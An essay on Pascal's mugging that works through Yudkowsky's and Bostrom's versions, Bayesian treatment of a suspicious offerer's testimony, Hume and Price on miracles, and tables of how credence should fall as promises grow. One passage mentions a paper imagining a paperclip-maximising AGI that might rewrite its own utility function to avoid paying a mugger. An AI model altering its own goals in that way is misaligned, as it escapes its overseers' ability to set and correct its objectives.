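# Pascal's mugging and the suspicious offer: how to update when an adversary chooses the wager

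## The mugging, and why the maker of the offer matters

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for something small, such as the money in a wallet, and promises a reward or threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance he keeps his word seems to justify handing it over. The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that one should live as if God exists, because doing so gains heaven if he does and loses only finite time and effort if he doesn't. Many critics of the Wager object to its reliance on an infinite reward, but the mugging works with finite amounts.

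Two short texts set the terms of the discussion: a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, and a 2009 dialogue by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In both, the man offering a tiny chance of a vast prize wants the buyer's wallet, and he picked the buyer, the price and the prize. His role is easy to overlook if the offer is treated as a strange lottery ticket. Whether it should change the buyer's estimate of the odds, and by how much, is a separate problem from how to act on tiny odds.

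### Two tools

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses an example from Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 imagined a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, which is 1,000 more than it costs, so someone who values every ducat equally should buy it.

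Bernoulli thought a rich man could sensibly buy the ticket but a pauper could not, because each extra ducat is worth less to a person the more money he has. Losing 9,000 ducats would hurt a pauper who somehow had them more than gaining 11,000 would help him. Utility measures what money is worth to a person, and it need not rise in proportion to the amount. Bostrom deliberately sets up the mugging so that the victim can't refuse on the grounds that extra gains are worth less to him.

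The probabilities in such a sum are usually the agent's own, and the usual word for an agent's own probability is *credence*. Bayes' rule describes how a credence should move when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* uses the example of a medical test in which sick patients turn a tongue depressor black three times as often as healthy ones do, a likelihood ratio of 3 : 1. There are four healthy patients for every sick one, so the odds of sickness before the test are 1 : 4. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 3 : 4, so a patient who blackens the tongue depressor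 has a 3 in 7 chance of being sick, or about 43%.

*Bayes' Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that evidence supports a hypothesis if and only if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. So a sincere tone of voice is no evidence of honesty if liars manage it as often as honest people do, and it is evidence against honesty if liars manage it more often.

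The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If a claim begins at one to a quadrillion, a test as good as the tongue depressor moves it only to three to a quadrillion. *Inductive Logic*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the familiar point that an extraordinary claim needs exceptionally strong evidence to overcome its initial implausibility. But the mugging can succeed without making the claim plausible, because if the agent gives it some credence, a large enough prize makes the expected value favor accepting the offer.

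### Five dollars and 3^^^^3 lives

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), someone demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computation that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

The number is written in Knuth's up-arrow notation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, three to the three to the three and so on, 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. A fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation, just as the third repeats the two-arrow operation. Writing out even 3^^^3 in ordinary digits would take vastly more atoms than the known universe contains, yet the instructions for computing it fit in a few lines.

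The point of the example is that such a large number has such a short description. Yudkowsky had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis's prior probability halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that produces it. A world with a wizard outside the simulation takes a long program to specify, so its prior is very small, but giving the wizard 3^^^^3 victims adds almost nothing to the program's length. Yudkowsky gives the example of a probability written as a decimal point, then a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

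He worried about an AI that reasoned this way. A person laughs the threat off, he wrote, and assumes that the mugger is "just a philosopher out for a fast buck." But for a program built to compute the probabilities and multiply, a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 lives could override every other consideration, including the fate of the Earth. A later paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), retells the threat with an artificial general intelligence that cares only about paperclips. A stranger claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale. A credence of one in a trillion is enough to make the machine pay, and the paper suggests that such a machine might want to rewrite its own utility function so that paying was no longer the best choice.

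"Out for a fast buck" is a judgement about the mugger's motive, and it is surely correct. But on Yudkowsky's numbers, even someone almost certain that the mugger is a fraud has far too much doubt left to justify refusing. Yudkowsky did not claim to have an answer. He said that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars, and one explanation he considered for his reluctance was an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments that "anyone could make." That comes close to a theory of suspicion, though he did not develop it.

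### Ten livres and 1,000 quadrillion happy days

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaces the threat with a promise and uses numbers simple enough to work out by hand. A Mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley and asks for his wallet, but has forgotten his gun. He offers instead to bring back double the wallet's value tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines, then declines ten times the value. When the Mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand. The Mugger then offers two thousand times the wallet's value.

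Pascal has a good reply. The wallet holds 10 livres. There may be one chance in a thousand of seeing 100 livres tomorrow, but the chance of seeing 20,000 is much lower, since he doubts that the Mugger has that much money. His credence falls as the promise grows, and as long as it falls fast enough, the Mugger can't persuade him to hand over the wallet.

The Mugger then offers utility instead of money. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to deliver any finite amount of utility he promises. This Pascal measures utility in happy days, counts two thousand of them as exactly twice as good as one thousand, and has no aversion to risk, so Bernoulli's point about the pauper does not help him. Pascal assigns a probability of one in a quadrillion to the Mugger having the powers, and one in 10 quadrillion to the Mugger having them and using them to keep any promise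 he makes, however extravagant.

The rest is multiplication. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, and Bostrom calls that amount 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The Mugger, feeling generous, promises 1,000 quadrillion:

*1,000 quadrillion × 1/(10 quadrillion) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 Utils*

The Mugger's final argument is that the deal gives Pascal an expected surplus of "nearly 100 Utils." Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. In general, accepting looks better than refusing whenever the credence in the offer times the stated payoff *N* is greater than the wallet's worth *w*.

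The mugging is usually taken to show that something is wrong with the rule of maximising expected value. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) lists it among the rule's awkward consequences, because the rule can require an agent to prefer a tiny chance of an astronomically large finite payoff to a certain, modest one, when that preference seems at best optional.

This reading passes over two details in the dialogue. The Mugger gets Pascal to state a credence first and names the reward afterwards, so the figure of one in 10 quadrillion covers "any promise" and takes no account of the one the Mugger then makes. Pascal also tells him, "Your conduct tonight has not inspired me with confidence in your honesty," but neither of them returns to the remark. Pascal may already have allowed for this distrust, since he states his credences after seeing that the Mugger has no gun and hearing the earlier offers.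 But he never asks in the dialogue how much more often frauds behave like this than Operators of the Seventh Dimension do.

At the final price, paying stops being worthwhile for Pascal once his credence falls below one in 1,000 quadrillion, a hundredfold drop. Because his credence is already so small, this takes evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1/100, meaning behaviour more than a hundred times as common among frauds as among honest wizards. The mugger's behaviour could plausibly provide such evidence.

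### Suspicion as a remedy

Two well-known remedies do not depend on the mugger's motives. One bounds utility, so that no promise can be valuable enough to offset a sufficiently small credence in it. The other has the agent treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero before calculating expected utility.

Either remedy would apply equally well to an honest casino with published odds. A remedy based on suspicion leaves Pascal's values and decision rule alone and disputes his credence, because he multiplied correctly but used the wrong probability. He can therefore remain an expected utility maximiser, but the remedy needs someone to suspect. The argument in Balfour's sequel, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), draws on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect it. It does not depend on the mugger's word, so doubting him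 does much less to weaken it.

When the offer comes from someone we might suspect, "don't trust him" combines several claims that need different arguments. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post raised most of these claims early on.

Bostrom's Mugger says that his testimony must count at least a little in favour of what he asserts, and one commenter agreed because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another objected that if the claim is false, the speaker is not a randomly chosen person, since he has opened the conversation with an outrageous lie told for profit. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, agree with the objector and add that a being with such powers would most likely not bother with Pascal's wallet, so the request is evidence against the powers. If an honest offerer is someone who can and will deliver, and a liar is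 someone who will not deliver and announces whatever number he expects to work, then the dispute is about whether the likelihood ratio, how often honest offerers make such requests divided by how often liars do, is above or below 1.

The size of the promise is further evidence, because a liar can easily add a zero. One commenter wondered why even a mugger who could carry out the threat would not exaggerate it tenfold and ask for six dollars, or ten. The size of the promise needs separate treatment from the fact of being asked, because the two may affect Pascal's credence differently as *N* grows. Suppose that being asked cuts his credence by a factor of a million. That is easily enough for him to refuse 1,000 quadrillion days, but not if the Mugger promises a million times as many. If the Mugger can name any number, Pascal can keep refusing only if his credence keeps falling as the promise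 grows.

Distrusting the mugger does not settle what Pascal should do either. The calculation that gave 99 Utils includes what may happen if Pascal pays, but nothing comparable if he refuses. Several commenters objected that the mugger might kill his victims after taking the five dollars, or spare them without it. In Hiller and Hasan's version, a stranger steps out of the shadows and asks about someone else in the alley, who might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for declining. Yudkowsky had already accepted this kind of reply to the original Wager, where for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it. But he did not think it worked against the mugging, because unless the finite possibilities on the two sides cancel exactly, any remaining difference is multiplied by 3^^^^3.

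Finally, the mugger can anticipate Pascal's reasoning. Bostrom's Mugger has heard that Pascal is a committed maximiser of expected utility, and he checks how Pascal values happy days before he makes the offer that works. A commenter on the 2007 post pointed out that a policy of heeding such threats would encourage other people to make them. So the agent's acceptance rule, his policy for which offers to take, affects which offers he receives. The comparison with the medical test breaks down here, because a tongue depressor keeps its 3 : 1 ratio however doctors act on the result. If Pascal lets it be known that he pays muggers who look him in the eye, liars will learn to do so, and the ratio he was relying on will fall towards 1, or below it.

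## What asking for the wallet reveals about the mugger

Hiller and Hasan support their point about the wallet with a calculation near the end of their sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. By then the Mugger has brought along a Boss whose powers exceed his own. The Stranger from the shadows thinks that if the powers were real, these people would be very unlikely to tell Pascal about them and try to get his wallet, because such a Boss "wouldn't need to bother with a trifle like Pascal's wallet."

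A footnote applies Bayes' rule to the request. In shorter notation, the formula is

*credence in the powers after the request = p × f / [p × f + (1 − p) × g]*

Here *p* is the prior, Pascal's credence before the stranger speaks that the stranger has such powers. The chance that someone with the powers would try to mug Pascal in this way is *f*, and the chance that someone without them would is *g*. The numerator is the chance that the stranger has the powers and mugs Pascal. The denominator adds the chance that he has no powers and mugs Pascal anyway. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives the share of such muggings that come from people with real powers.

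Hiller and Hasan say that *f* is "intuitively much lower" than *g*. If so, the Mugger's testimony should not raise Pascal's credence in the powers, contrary to what they take Bostrom and Yudkowsky to suggest. They don't estimate either probability, though the values matter a good deal.

### A discount of a hundred

Suppose that Pascal's prior for the powers is 10^-12, or one in a trillion. Suppose also that one in a million people with such powers (10^-6) would ask a passing stranger for his wallet like this, and that one ordinary person in 10,000 (10^-4) would. The likelihood ratio is 10^-6 divided by 10^-4, which is 1/100, and the formula gives

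*10^-18 / (10^-18 + 10^-4) ≈ 10^-14*

The first term in the denominator is too small to matter, so the posterior probability is the prior times the likelihood ratio. The man is now a hundred times less likely to have the powers than he was before he spoke.

The Mugger's final offer in Bostrom's dialogue is 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10^18 Utils. If the Mugger's powers guarantee delivery, the offer is worth 10^18 × 10^-14 = 10^4 Utils to Pascal, while the wallet is worth 1. Without the discount, the offer would be worth a million Utils. So Pascal can accept everything in the footnote, calculate correctly, and still conclude that he should hand over the wallet.

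A harsher view of the request only moves the point at which this happens. With the same prior and a wallet worth 1 Util:

| Likelihood ratio of the request | Credence afterwards | Promise at which paying breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no discount) | 10^-12 | 10^12 Utils |
| 1/100 | 10^-14 | 10^14 Utils |
| 1 in a million | 10^-18 | 10^18 Utils |
| 1 in 10^50 | 10^-62 | 10^62 Utils |

The break-even promise is the wallet's worth *w* divided by the remaining credence, so it is finite as long as that credence is above zero. Yudkowsky's mugger could exceed every figure in the last column by writing 3^^^^3. He can offset any fixed discount to the credence by promising more.

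Pascal can also count the request as evidence only once. The prior in the formula is his credence before the mugger asks for the wallet. If the one in a quadrillion that he states in Bostrom's dialogue already takes the request into account, he can't multiply it by 1/100 to get one in 100 quadrillion.

### When someone's word counts against him

Bostrom's Mugger, who holds that his word must count for something, would reject the ratio of 1/100. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post supported that view by appealing to people's general habit of keeping their word. Someone objected that a generalisation about people need not cover an entity from outside the Matrix. The reply was that the entity would still be a person in the sense of a thinking being, so its words would still be linked to its actions, though perhaps more weakly. Another commenter doubted that one can presume honesty even between humans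 when the incentive to lie is so blatant.

The appeal to people's general honesty averages over everything people say, but testimony lowers credence in a particular claim when people are more likely to make that claim if it is false than if it is true. Strangers are nearly always right when they tell you the time, but that record doesn't support a stranger who says he is fabulously rich and needs to borrow bus fare. His saying so probably makes his wealth less credible.

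Still, the Mugger has a point, because his announcement can be evidence that he has powers even if his request for a wallet is evidence that he doesn't. Suppose that one in 100 people with the powers would announce them to a stranger, while only one ordinary person in 10,000 would claim to have them. The announcement alone then multiplies the odds that he has the powers by 100, which is more than the Mugger asked for. Now suppose that only one in 10,000 people who truthfully announce such powers goes on to ask for a wallet, while practically everyone who announces them falsely does. The request then has a likelihood ratio of 1/10,000. Multiplying this by the announcement's ratio of 100 gives 1/100, the same figure as before.

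On these numbers the Mugger is right about his word and Hiller and Hasan are right about the mugging. It also follows that a man who claimed cosmic powers and then wandered off without wanting anything would leave Pascal slightly more inclined to believe him. (Only slightly, since a hundred times one in a trillion is one in 10 billion.)

One commenter thought it very implausible that the threat could be "literally zero Bayesian evidence", and another called it a shred of evidence that tips the expected utility massively towards paying. The first commenter seems right, but the threat could be evidence either for or against the mugger's ability to carry it out, and the second commenter assumes that it is evidence for.

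### Hume's dead man and Price's lottery

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume imagines someone claiming to have seen a dead man restored to life. Hume asks whether it is more probable that the event happened than that the witness is lying or mistaken. He will "always reject the greater miracle," so he believes the witness only if the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous than the event. It would not be miraculous for a mugger to lie, so a Pascal who followed Hume would not believe him.

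Richard Price, the minister and mathematician who published Bayes's work after his death, replied to Hume in 1767. Earman reprints the reply in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) and considers it philosophically more interesting than George Campbell's better-known one. Price imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon events, such as a man living in his hundredth year, another being killed by lightning, and a woman giving birth to triplets. Each event is much rarer than a mistake in the newspaper. A reader who rejected all nine reports for that reason would be treating a newspaper that is right six times in nine as if it were always wrong.

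Price's stronger example is a lottery. The odds against any particular result are enormous, yet we believe even an ordinary report of it without hesitation. Price concludes that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth." If he is right, the improbability of the Seventh Dimension is not by itself a reason to trust the Mugger's testimony less.

Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, explains why Hume's rule fails here. In the example, a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a careless newspaper clerk writes down the right number 99 times in 100 and otherwise a wrong number at random. The newspaper reports that your ticket has won. Under Hume's rule you shouldn't believe it, since a mistake (1 in 100) is likelier than a win (1 in 1,000). But to report your win falsely, the clerk must make a mistake and then pick your number out of the 999 wrong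 ones. The chance of a true report that you won is 0.099%, against 0.001% for a false one, so you can be 99% confident that you won.

The example works because the clerk's errors scatter, and Price knew that a liar's do not. He observed that we would readily believe that number 1500 came up first in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally likely. Someone who says that he heard his own age, the day of the month and the year called out together will have trouble convincing anybody, but if he merely repeats the numbers and his listeners notice the coincidence themselves, they will believe him. In Price's best example, some people have bet that a certain number will come up first, and a man who knows about the bet reports that very number. They doubt him, even if he has no stake in it. They would believe the same report from a stranger who had never heard of the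 bet, because he would probably have had no reason to choose that number except that it was true.

The mugger is like the man who knows about the wager, only worse, since he stands to gain a wallet. That is a good reason not to believe him, but it doesn't by itself make his claim evidence *against* the powers, as a small change to the lottery shows. Suppose the clerk is now accurate but dishonest, and one week in 100 he reports number 1 whatever the true result. He always reports number 1 when it wins and reports it one time in 100 when it loses, so the likelihood ratio is 100. A report that number 1 has won raises the chance that it did from 0.1% to about 9%. The report is probably a lie, but it should still make you think number 1 is a much better bet than you did before.

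Even if the mugger is almost certainly lying, it does not follow that his making the claim lowers its probability. Millican gives another, more extreme example, a daily draw with four possible outcomes, each much rarer than the one before. Suppose the rarest comes up about once in a million draws, and the newspaper prints the right result 97% of the time and each wrong one 1% of the time. A report of the rarest outcome is true only about once in 10,000 times, yet it makes that outcome nearly a hundred times likelier than it was before the report.

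McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, reaches a similar result by formal modelling. A witness who reports something improbable may lose credibility by doing so, but not when the event is improbable only because it is so specific, such as a particular number winning a fair lottery. Even when a witness loses credibility, his report can still be substantial evidence for what he says.

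So a motive for lying is not enough for Hiller and Hasan's conclusion. It also requires that people with real powers make this sort of request less often than frauds do. The lottery case is different because the true result is always reported, whereas, if they are right, someone with real powers would hardly ever ask for a wallet.

Hume's rule is also limited as a defence against muggers because it tests whether to believe a claim, and the Mugger never asked to be believed. Millican repairs the rule by comparing the improbable event with a false report of that very event. Testimony can make the event more probable than not only if such a false report would be even less probable than the event itself. On the figures used above, Pascal's prior for the powers is one in a trillion, while one ordinary stranger in 10,000 would make this pitch, so the Mugger fails the repaired test by a factor of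 100 million. But he was content with a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, which the test doesn't rule out.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey drew a bolder conclusion about a person from the offer they make. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with every head, so the expected prize is infinite. Hiller and Hasan quote his rebuttal that anyone who offers the game "is a liar, for he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank." If Jeffrey is right, no honest person can make this offer, and the likelihood ratio is zero. Hiller and Hasan don't think this rules out their Mugger, who needs only some chance of delivering the payoff, not a bank that Pascal could inspect.

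Bostrom's Mugger has also told several stories before he claims to have magical powers, starting with the one about the gun he forgot to bring. McGrew's earlier paper, *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* (2012), discusses a man called Henry who keeps telling remarkable stories. Each story can confirm only its own event, but every story also confirms that Henry is a liar, so he becomes less credible as he tells more of them. This argument requires the events to be independent. The Mugger's promises are not, because his powers, if real, would let him keep all of them. But the powers don't explain the gun story, since a man who can grant any finite amount of utility has no obvious reason to start by threatening to shoot somebody, and even less reason to forget the gun.

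### Who asks strangers for wallets

Everything now rests on the two chances in Hiller and Hasan's formula. The chance that someone *without* powers would make the offer is the easier one to think about, since we know what people are like. It is a sum over different kinds of people, and here is one invented way of reaching the 1 in 10,000 used above:

| Kind of stranger | Share of strangers | Chance that he tries this | Product |
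| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Con artist | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Joker | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deluded person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Philosopher | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 | 2 in 100,000 |

Nobody should take the individual figures seriously, but it matters that there are several rows, because ruling one out doesn't rescue the Mugger's claim. If Pascal learned that the man was no con artist, the total would only halve, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 1/100 to 1/50. Price named two causes of false testimony, the intention to deceive and the danger of being deceived. The deluded man belongs to the second, since he believes what he says. Even proof that the Mugger was sincere would not rule out the deluded man's row, and the ratio would be 1/20, so the performance would still be evidence against the powers.

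The other chance, that someone *with* the powers would ask, is much harder to estimate, because a being from another dimension might well have strange motives. When Pascal wonders whether the deal is legitimate, Bostrom's Mugger says that livres are worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension, that the wallet will give its economy a major boost, and that a great many orphans will benefit. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that the being might be threatening people just to test them, and Yudkowsky mentions an "Unseen Magical Prankster".

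Suppose that one in 1,000 beings with the powers trades in foreign currency, and that one trader in ten would approach a man in an alley to get some. Then one in 10,000 beings with the powers would ask for the wallet, the same rate as for ordinary people. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the request gives Pascal no evidence either way. If one in 100 is a trader, the ratio is 10 and the request counts in the Mugger's favour. The Mugger's speech about trade doesn't establish either figure, because a con artist could make the same speech.

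Hume would say that Pascal shouldn't guess. In a passage that Millican quotes, he argues that we can know the attributes or actions of an Almighty Being only from our experience of what it has produced in the ordinary course of nature. Hume meant this as a point against miracles, but it is also a problem for Hiller and Hasan, since "wouldn't need to bother" is a claim about what a nearly almighty being would do. Millican thinks Hume's argument is flawed, because it could be entirely rational to see an intelligent purpose at work if stars spelled out religious messages or meteorites systematically struck evil people. That seems right, but it helps only after the being has done something that ordinary causes can't easily explain, and they easily explain a man in an alley asking for money.

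A better defence of the premise starts from Pascal's ignorance. If he has no idea what such a being would want, he has to spread his credence over everything it might do. It might rearrange galaxies, ignore humanity, or do something no human has a word for. Asking one man for 10 livres is a very small part of that range, just as your ticket is a small part of the numbers the careless clerk might write down by mistake. But Pascal knows that many ordinary people want money. So a ratio below 1 looks like a sensible guess, although it would be hard to defend 1/100 against someone who preferred 1/10 or one in a million.

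The same ignorance limits how small the likelihood ratio can be. Suppose Pascal allows one chance in a billion that people with such powers, if they exist, ask for wallets at least as often as everybody else does. Then the ratio is at least one in a billion, however unlikely he thinks the request would be otherwise. If he starts from one in a trillion, his credence after the request is at least 10^-21, and a promise of 10^22 Utils is worth at least 10 Utils to him. To turn that offer down because of the request alone, he would have to be more than 99.9999999% sure that people with such powers ask for wallets less often than everybody else does.

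## What the size of the promise reveals

The mugger's request for the wallet lowers Pascal's credence by a fixed factor, but the mugger can always promise more. If Pascal's suspicion is to keep up, the size of the promise must lower his credence further.

When the Mugger was offering livres, Pascal lowered his credence as the promise rose. Baumann (2009) replied to Bostrom in the same issue of the journal with *Counting on numbers*, which objects that Pascal has to state his credence before he hears the promise. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 blog post, summarizes Baumann's answer as the claim that Pascal's credence in the Mugger's honesty should depend on how much utility the Mugger promises.

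In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the essayist Gwern Branwen agrees with Baumann but complains that he merely calls a credence independent of the amount "extremely implausible". Gwern tries to show that no such credence can exist. He argues that the Mugger might promise any of infinitely many whole numbers, that each deserves a credence above zero, and that infinitely many such credences could only add up to 1 or to infinity, both of which are absurd. This is a mistake, because they can add up to much less than 1. The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1, so if you divide every term by 10 quadrillion, the total is one in 10 quadrillion.

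Pascal can coherently have a single credence for whatever promise comes next, which is the average of his credences in the particular promises, weighted by how likely the Mugger is to make each one. His error is to keep using that average after he hears which promise it is. Even the Mugger in Hiller and Hasan's sequel concedes this when he tells Pascal that the amount will be "new information" and that a lower probability might then make sense.

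A bigger promise should lower Pascal's credence only if large numbers come disproportionately from frauds. The Mugger claims the power to deliver *any* finite amount, so if he is telling the truth, he can keep a large promise as easily as a small one. But even a being with unlimited powers has to name some number, and so does a fraud, so Pascal should compare how often each would name this one. If both choose numbers in the same way, his credence stays at one in 10 quadrillion however large the promise, and the Mugger gets the wallet.

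The economist Robin Hanson made a suggestion along these lines two days after Yudkowsky's post appeared. Other commenters wanted to give a low prior probability to states of the world in which huge numbers of people get hurt. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such states have a "low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect." (Yudkowsky took this up in a different form, which grew into the leverage penalty, a prior that makes the chance of being able to affect N people fall in proportion to 1/N.)

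A low correlation between threats and catastrophes is not enough, though. If the two were unrelated, hearing the threat would leave Pascal's credence unchanged, and 3^^^^3 would still outweigh it unless that credence was already small enough. Hanson's suggestion needs a stronger form, in which claims become *worse* evidence as they get bigger.

Competition between muggers is one reason to expect larger promises to be less credible. If the argument for paying worked, many people would try it, and each would want to name a bigger number than the others. A modest threat might come from someone who means it. But the larger the number, the more likely it is that the speaker picked it to outbid everyone else. For large enough numbers this becomes almost certain, and the chance that he is truthfully describing his powers shrinks towards zero. This argument doesn't require large numbers to be complicated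 or unnatural, so Pascal can accept that 3^^^^3 is very easy to describe and still think the mugger made up his claim.

I would trust the direction of this argument more than its strength. "Towards zero" is compatible with getting there very slowly.

### How fast credence has to fall

Gwern distinguishes three cases. Credence can fall more slowly than the promise grows, in proportion to it, or faster. Here is an example of each, with *N* for the stated payoff in Utils:

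| Credence in a promise of N | Worth of the offer | At N = one million | At N = one trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/(1,000 × √N) | √N/1,000 | 1 Util | 1,000 Utils |
| 1/(1,000 × N) | 1/1,000 | 0.001 Utils | 0.001 Utils |
| 1/(1,000 × N²) | 1/(1,000 × N) | a billionth of a Util | 10^-15 Utils |

In the top row, Pascal's credence does tend to zero. When the Mugger promises a trillion Utils, Pascal thinks he has only a one-in-a-billion chance of receiving them, but he should still hand over a wallet worth 1 Util.

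In the other two rows, adding zeros does not help the Mugger. No promise is large enough to justify handing over the wallet if *N* times the credence always stays below a fixed ceiling that is less than the wallet is worth. If credence falls exactly in proportion as *N* grows, every offer is worth the same, so someone who refuses a small promise will refuse a large one for the same wallet.

Gwern prefers credence that falls in proportion to the size of the promise over credence that falls faster. He argues from a variation on the mugging in which the mugger asks for a penny instead of $20 and mentions that he will ask 1,999 more times. If credence falls faster than the promise grows, Pascal may accept each small deal but refuse the single large one, even though the totals are the same. Gwern thinks proportional credence avoids this inconsistency.

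Accepting a penny deal from the Mugger does not commit Pascal to accepting a $20 deal. Suppose each deal promises a thousand times the payment, and Pascal's credence in a promise of N dollars is 1/N (for promises above a dollar). The penny deal promises $10 and Pascal gives it one chance in ten, so its expected value is $1. The $20 deal promises $20,000 and he gives it one chance in 20,000, so its expected value is also $1. He therefore pays the penny and refuses to pay the $20. He would treat the two deals alike only if his credence ignored the amount promised, as the Mugger hopes it will.

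The flip seems fairly harmless. Plenty of sensible people would risk a penny on a stranger but not $20, and if Pascal hears about all 2,000 instalments at the start, he can treat them as one promise of $20,000. I don't see a reason here to prefer one rate of fall to another. The rate ought to depend on who makes large promises and how often.

### Honest offerers and liars

Call the share of honest offerers among people who make this sort of offer *h*. (This already takes account of the request for the wallet.) A share *q(N)* of the honest offerers announce the number *N*, and so does a share *r(N)* of the liars. By Bayes' rule,

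*chance of honesty given N = h × q(N) / [h × q(N) + (1 − h) × r(N)]*

and the offer is worth *N* times that. When *h* is small, the chance of honesty is roughly *h* × *q(N)*/*r(N)*, as long as the result is still small. Pascal's credence before he hears the number is just *h*, and the number moves it up or down according to whether honest offerers or liars say it more often.

What happens next depends on the two distributions. The table gives the worth of the offer in Utils for three pairs of them, with *h* at one in a million. "N^-3" means that the share announcing *N* is proportional to 1/N³, and so on. (I have left out the constants that make the shares add up to one. They would change the entries by a factor of about two at most.)

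| Promise N | q as N^-3, r as N^-1.5 | q as N^-2, r as N^-1.5 | q as N^-3, r as N^-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^4 | 10^-8 | 0.0001 | 99 |
| 10^8 | 10^-10 | 0.01 | 99 million |
| 10^12 | 10^-12 | 1 | about 10^12 |
| 10^16 | 10^-14 | 100 | about 10^16 |

With the first pair, suspicion grows fast enough to outweigh the larger promise. Each time the promise grows tenfold, honest people who would make it become a thousand times rarer, while liars who would make it become only about 32 times rarer. The chance that the offer is honest therefore falls about 32-fold, and the expected payoff falls to about a third of what it was.

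The second pair is more troubling because Pascal's suspicions are still correct. Liars are more likely than honest people to promise large amounts, and each zero added to the promise lowers his credence by a factor of about three. But each zero also multiplies the payoff by ten, so the offer's expected value keeps rising, and at a trillion Utils the offer is worth giving up his wallet for.

In the third pair, liars rarely name huge numbers. An ordinary swindler wants people to believe him, so he promises to double their money, as Bostrom's Mugger does at first. If all frauds were this careful, an enormous promise would be a sign of honesty, and at 10^8 Utils Pascal would be 99% sure that the man could deliver. In real life, though, jokers, deluded people and philosophers make extravagant promises freely, so Pascal should give *r* more weight at large numbers.

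In these patterns, *r* is a fixed habit, but a liar who knew how Pascal reasons could choose his numbers accordingly. There is still a limit on what suspicion can achieve, whatever numbers liars choose.

### A limit that liars can't change

The limit follows from averaging the worth of the offer over everything a stranger might announce. The share of all offers that announce *N* is

*h × q(N) + (1 − h) × r(N)*

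and an offer that announces *N* is worth

*N × h × q(N) / [h × q(N) + (1 − h) × r(N)]*

Multiply the two and the bracket cancels, leaving *N* × *h* × *q(N)*. The liars' distribution has dropped out. Adding up over every *N* gives

*average worth of an offer after updating = h × (mean of q)*

where the mean of *q* is the average amount that honest offerers announce.

If this mean is infinite, the offers can't all be worth less than some finite ceiling, because their average would then be below it too. So whatever the liars do, some offers are worth more than any given ceiling, and there is always a number the mugger could promise that would get the wallet.

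An offer of *N* is worth refusing only if a large enough share of liars announce *N*, and these shares can't add up to more than one. If *q* falls as N^-2, the shares would have to fall no faster than 1/N, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no finite sum. No choice of *r* can therefore make every offer worth refusing when *q* falls as N^-2, because the mean of *q* is infinite. A different *r* would only have changed the numbers at which Pascal pays in the middle column of the table.

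If the mean is finite, the lowest possible ceiling on an offer's worth is *h* times the mean. Liars reach it when they distribute their offers so that every offer has the same worth, which is Gwern's proportional case. If *q* falls as N^-3, the liars' distribution must fall roughly as N^-2. The mean is then about 1.4, so with *h* at one in a million, every offer is worth 1.4 millionths of a Util.

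But a finite mean doesn't guarantee that Pascal should keep his wallet. In the third column of the table, *q* again falls as N^-3 and the average offer is again worth 1.4 millionths of a Util, yet Pascal should accept a promise of 10^8. The average stays low because fewer than one announcement in 10^22 is that large, but Pascal decides after hearing the number, when its rarity no longer lowers the value of the offer. So suspicion works only if the mean is finite and liars say large numbers often enough.

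For money the mean is finite, because nobody can hand over more than exists. This is one way to understand why the Mugger stopped offering livres and turned to magic.

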